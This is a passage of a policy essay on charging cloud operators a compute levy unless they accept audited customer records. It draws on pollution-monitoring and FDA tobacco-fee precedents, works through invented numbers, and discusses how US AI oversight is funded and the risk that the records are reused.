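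A simulation with invented numbers compared voluntary monitoring, compulsory monitoring and a flat fee for everyone with an ideal in which the regulator knows every firm's emissions. Voluntary monitoring lost 7.87% of the ideal welfare, compulsory monitoring 8.53% and the flat fee 10.78%. Giving firms a choice about monitoring therefore had a small advantage at best, and when the simulation began with heavy pollution and the harm was severe, voluntary and compulsory monitoring gave identical results. By the tenth period every firm still operating had accepted monitoring, but about 38% of firms had closed.

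The default charge can also adjust automatically. In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, firms that don't disclose their emissions pay a tax based on the average emissions of all such firms, rather than their own. Suppose five firms of equal size do $0, $2, $4, $6 and $8 of harm per unit of output, and disclosure costs 50 cents per unit. The average is $4, so the two cleanest firms disclose. The average for the rest rises to $6, so the $4 firm discloses. It then rises to $7, and the $6 firm discloses too. The dirtiest firm never discloses, but it pays the full $8. The paper applies this tax to methane from oil and gas fields and finds significant welfare gains.

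This version works only if the government knows total emissions, even if it can't tell who caused them. Nobody knows how much fraud people commit with rented chips, so a regulator couldn't calculate the default charge for that fraud this way.

### A cloud operator's choice

As an illustration, suppose a cloud operator owes 10% of its compute spending unless it keeps customer records that independent auditors check. The audit costs 2% of that spending. If d is what disclosure costs the operator, it opts in when

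2% + d < 10%,

or whenever d is below 8%. An operator that spends $500 million chooses between a $50 million levy and a $10 million audit, so it opts in if disclosure costs it less than $40 million. That cost includes customers who leave, secrets that leak and penalties for anything the auditors find.

| Invented operator | Audit | Disclosure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cloud company | 2% | 1% | Opts in |
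| Host for banks and law firms | 2% | 9% | Pays the levy |
| Small company with $8 million of compute spending | 12.5% | 1% | Pays the levy |
| Host whose customers pay for secrecy | 2% | 30% | Pays the levy |

The small company stays out because even a basic audit costs $1 million. Simpler audits for small operators would fix that. The host that serves banks has honest customers who need confidentiality, and the levy penalises it for taking their business.

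The last operator may be glad to pay the levy, because it earns an extra 30% from customers who want no questions asked and the levy takes only a third of that. It can also pass the cost on to customers. The fraudster who rents ten chips for a day and expects to earn $50,000 would pay only $48 more. A levy above 32% would in theory make disclosure cheaper, but an operator that expects prosecution would more likely falsify its records or move abroad.

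An operator's choice between paying the levy and being audited does give inspectors a clue about its honesty. Suppose five of 100 operators are dishonest and all five pay the levy, while 85 of the 95 honest ones opt in to audits. One in three of the 15 payers is then dishonest, compared with one in 20 of all operators. But if inspectors start with the payers, dishonest operators have a reason to opt in with false records, so inspectors would have to visit some audited companies too.

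The original was also attractive because a pollution monitor measures the harm a firm does and the firm pays for it, whereas the AI version relies on audited customer records, which show only who rented the chips. An operator could therefore earn its rebate while a customer with genuine papers committed fraud. Making the operator liable for fraud that a proper check would have caught would tie the charge more closely to the operator's conduct.

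### One meter for tax and safety

Tax collectors and safety regulators often need the same figures. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. He thinks identity checks based on chip-hours need some engineering but no new research, while on-chip meters still need new research. Irwin and colleagues propose token audits that would also start from cloud companies' records.

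Electricity meters are a rougher guide. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant load of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a sixth of the minimum for Virginia's tax. Ansari also notes that no published study measures how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training in power readings.

A provider could use the chip-hours on each bill to identify customers above a threshold and check only their identities, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. Customers below the threshold would pay any levy through their provider without giving the provider more personal information.

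A shared meter also allows one false figure to defeat both systems. Suppose a customer uses 80 million chip-hours at $2 each and the provider reports 68 million, just below the 69 million that corresponds to 10²⁶ FLOP. With a 10% levy on rentals, the provider saves $2.4 million and its customer avoids the check. The missing 12 million chip-hours would use about 18 million kilowatt-hours, which an inspector could easily overlook at a site that draws a constant 500 megawatts, because it is only 0.4% of the site's annual electricity use.

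The customer's tax return may be a better check. Companies normally deduct computing costs from taxable profit, so the customer has a reason to report the full $160 million. A tax office that compared the return with the provider's report would find the $24 million that the provider had left out. The incentive is weaker for AI companies that are still making losses, because a deduction doesn't lower their tax bill for that year.

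### Paying for the inspectors

A levy can help pay for monitoring even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Faivre and Cen give funding for regulators as one of their three main reasons to tax AI, because audits and testing require experts whom governments struggle to hire.

The main US agency for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) described a request to raise the center's funding to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

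Members of Congress have proposed larger sums. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported later that month that a House panel had approved a bill to establish the centre in law. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress normally has to provide the money separately.

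The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays for its regulation of tobacco entirely from fees on tobacco manufacturers and importers, as the agency's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* explains.

| Programme | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| US AI centre, present budget | 10 million |
| US AI centre, 2027 request | 28 million |
| British counterpart, implied by ABC News | About 80 million |
| US AI centre, June 2026 draft bill | 100 million |
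| FDA tobacco compliance and enforcement, 2025 | 143.8 million |
| FDA tobacco fees, full amount authorised | 712 million |

The tobacco total also covers scientific research and public education campaigns, so it isn't a funding target for AI. But the FDA spends about 14 times as much on tobacco compliance and enforcement alone as the AI centre receives for all its work.

Fairly small levies could close the gap. Virginia's first $26 million from its electricity tax would have paid for the centre for two and a half years, and $100 million is less than 6% of the annual revenue that Salinas projects from her federal version. Neither tax reserves any money for AI oversight. New York's RAISE Act does fund oversight with a levy, but it charges AI developers a fee instead of taxing inputs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes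 a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will share the office's costs, and that California's law has no such charge.

The FDA's tobacco fee shows how a reserved fee can become outdated. It covers only six older classes of tobacco, so e-cigarette makers pay nothing, although their products account for a sizeable part of the agency's workload. An AI fee tied to today's largest models could similarly miss whatever needs most attention in ten years. The total the FDA is authorised to collect has also stayed at $712 million since 2019. A bill in the U.S. Congress would raise it to $826.2 million in 2027, adjust it for inflation after that and extend the fee to all tobacco products.

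A levy doesn't guarantee that the agency will spend the money it receives. The FDA carried $374 million of tobacco fees into the 2026 fiscal year, partly because its parent department had ordered spending cuts. A levy also wouldn't settle who controls the AI centre. ABC News reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

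### Reused records

Customer records that a company keeps to earn a rebate could later help the government look for critics or migrants. US law makes tax returns confidential, with exceptions that include some for criminal investigations. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to use one of these exceptions to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, which led to lawsuits.

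Reuse would also weaken the scheme, because fewer operators would opt in. Millock and colleagues assume that the regulator doesn't use a firm's past records against it. In the cloud illustration, an operator with a disclosure cost of 4% opts in. If fear of reuse drives away customers worth another 5%, its disclosure cost rises to 9% and it pays the levy instead. A legal ban on other uses would therefore protect both the customers and the scheme.

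The safest design limits the data the tax office could reuse. The operator can keep the customer records, let auditors inspect them and send the tax office only a certificate and a total. Totals are sometimes enough for a regulator too. FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* uses excise-tax totals to divide fees among product classes, without identifying individual smokers. About 84% of the fees fall on cigarettes.

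### Revenue that depends on failure

A default charge raises the most money when companies refuse monitoring. If 100 operators each spend $100 million on compute and none opts in to monitoring, a 10% levy raises $1 billion. If 90 opt in, it raises $100 million, and the regulator has 90 sets of audits to check. An agency funded by the levy would lose revenue as it succeeded in getting operators to opt in, and a government that relied on the money might make monitoring harder to choose.

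A government that replaced wage taxes with a token tax would have a similar incentive to protect the revenue. Passing the tax early, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, wouldn't remove that incentive.

The tobacco fee is a better model for funding the agency. Congress fixes the total, so the FDA gains nothing if people smoke more. An AI oversight fee could work the same way, with monitored and unmonitored companies sharing a fixed cost. The default charge could then go to the public, for example as an equal payment to each household, so that inspectors' salaries wouldn't depend on it. Households might still come to rely on the payment, but a small, variable one would create less dependence than a permanent programme would.

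### Paying for permission

People may treat a charge as the price of doing something they used to avoid. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents at day-care centres in Haifa came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A cloud operator that pays a 10% levy might likewise conclude that it has bought the right not to check who its customers are, and a court might find it harder to call not checking negligent.

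The law can prevent this by stating that payment gives no protection from lawsuits, inspections or criminal charges. Tobacco companies, for example, pay fees to the FDA but still need its authorisation before they sell a new product, and the FDA can inspect and fine them afterwards.

Letting operators pay a levy instead of being monitored suits only harms that money can repair. An operator that rents a customer enough chips to train one of the most powerful models should have to check that customer's identity, however much it pays.
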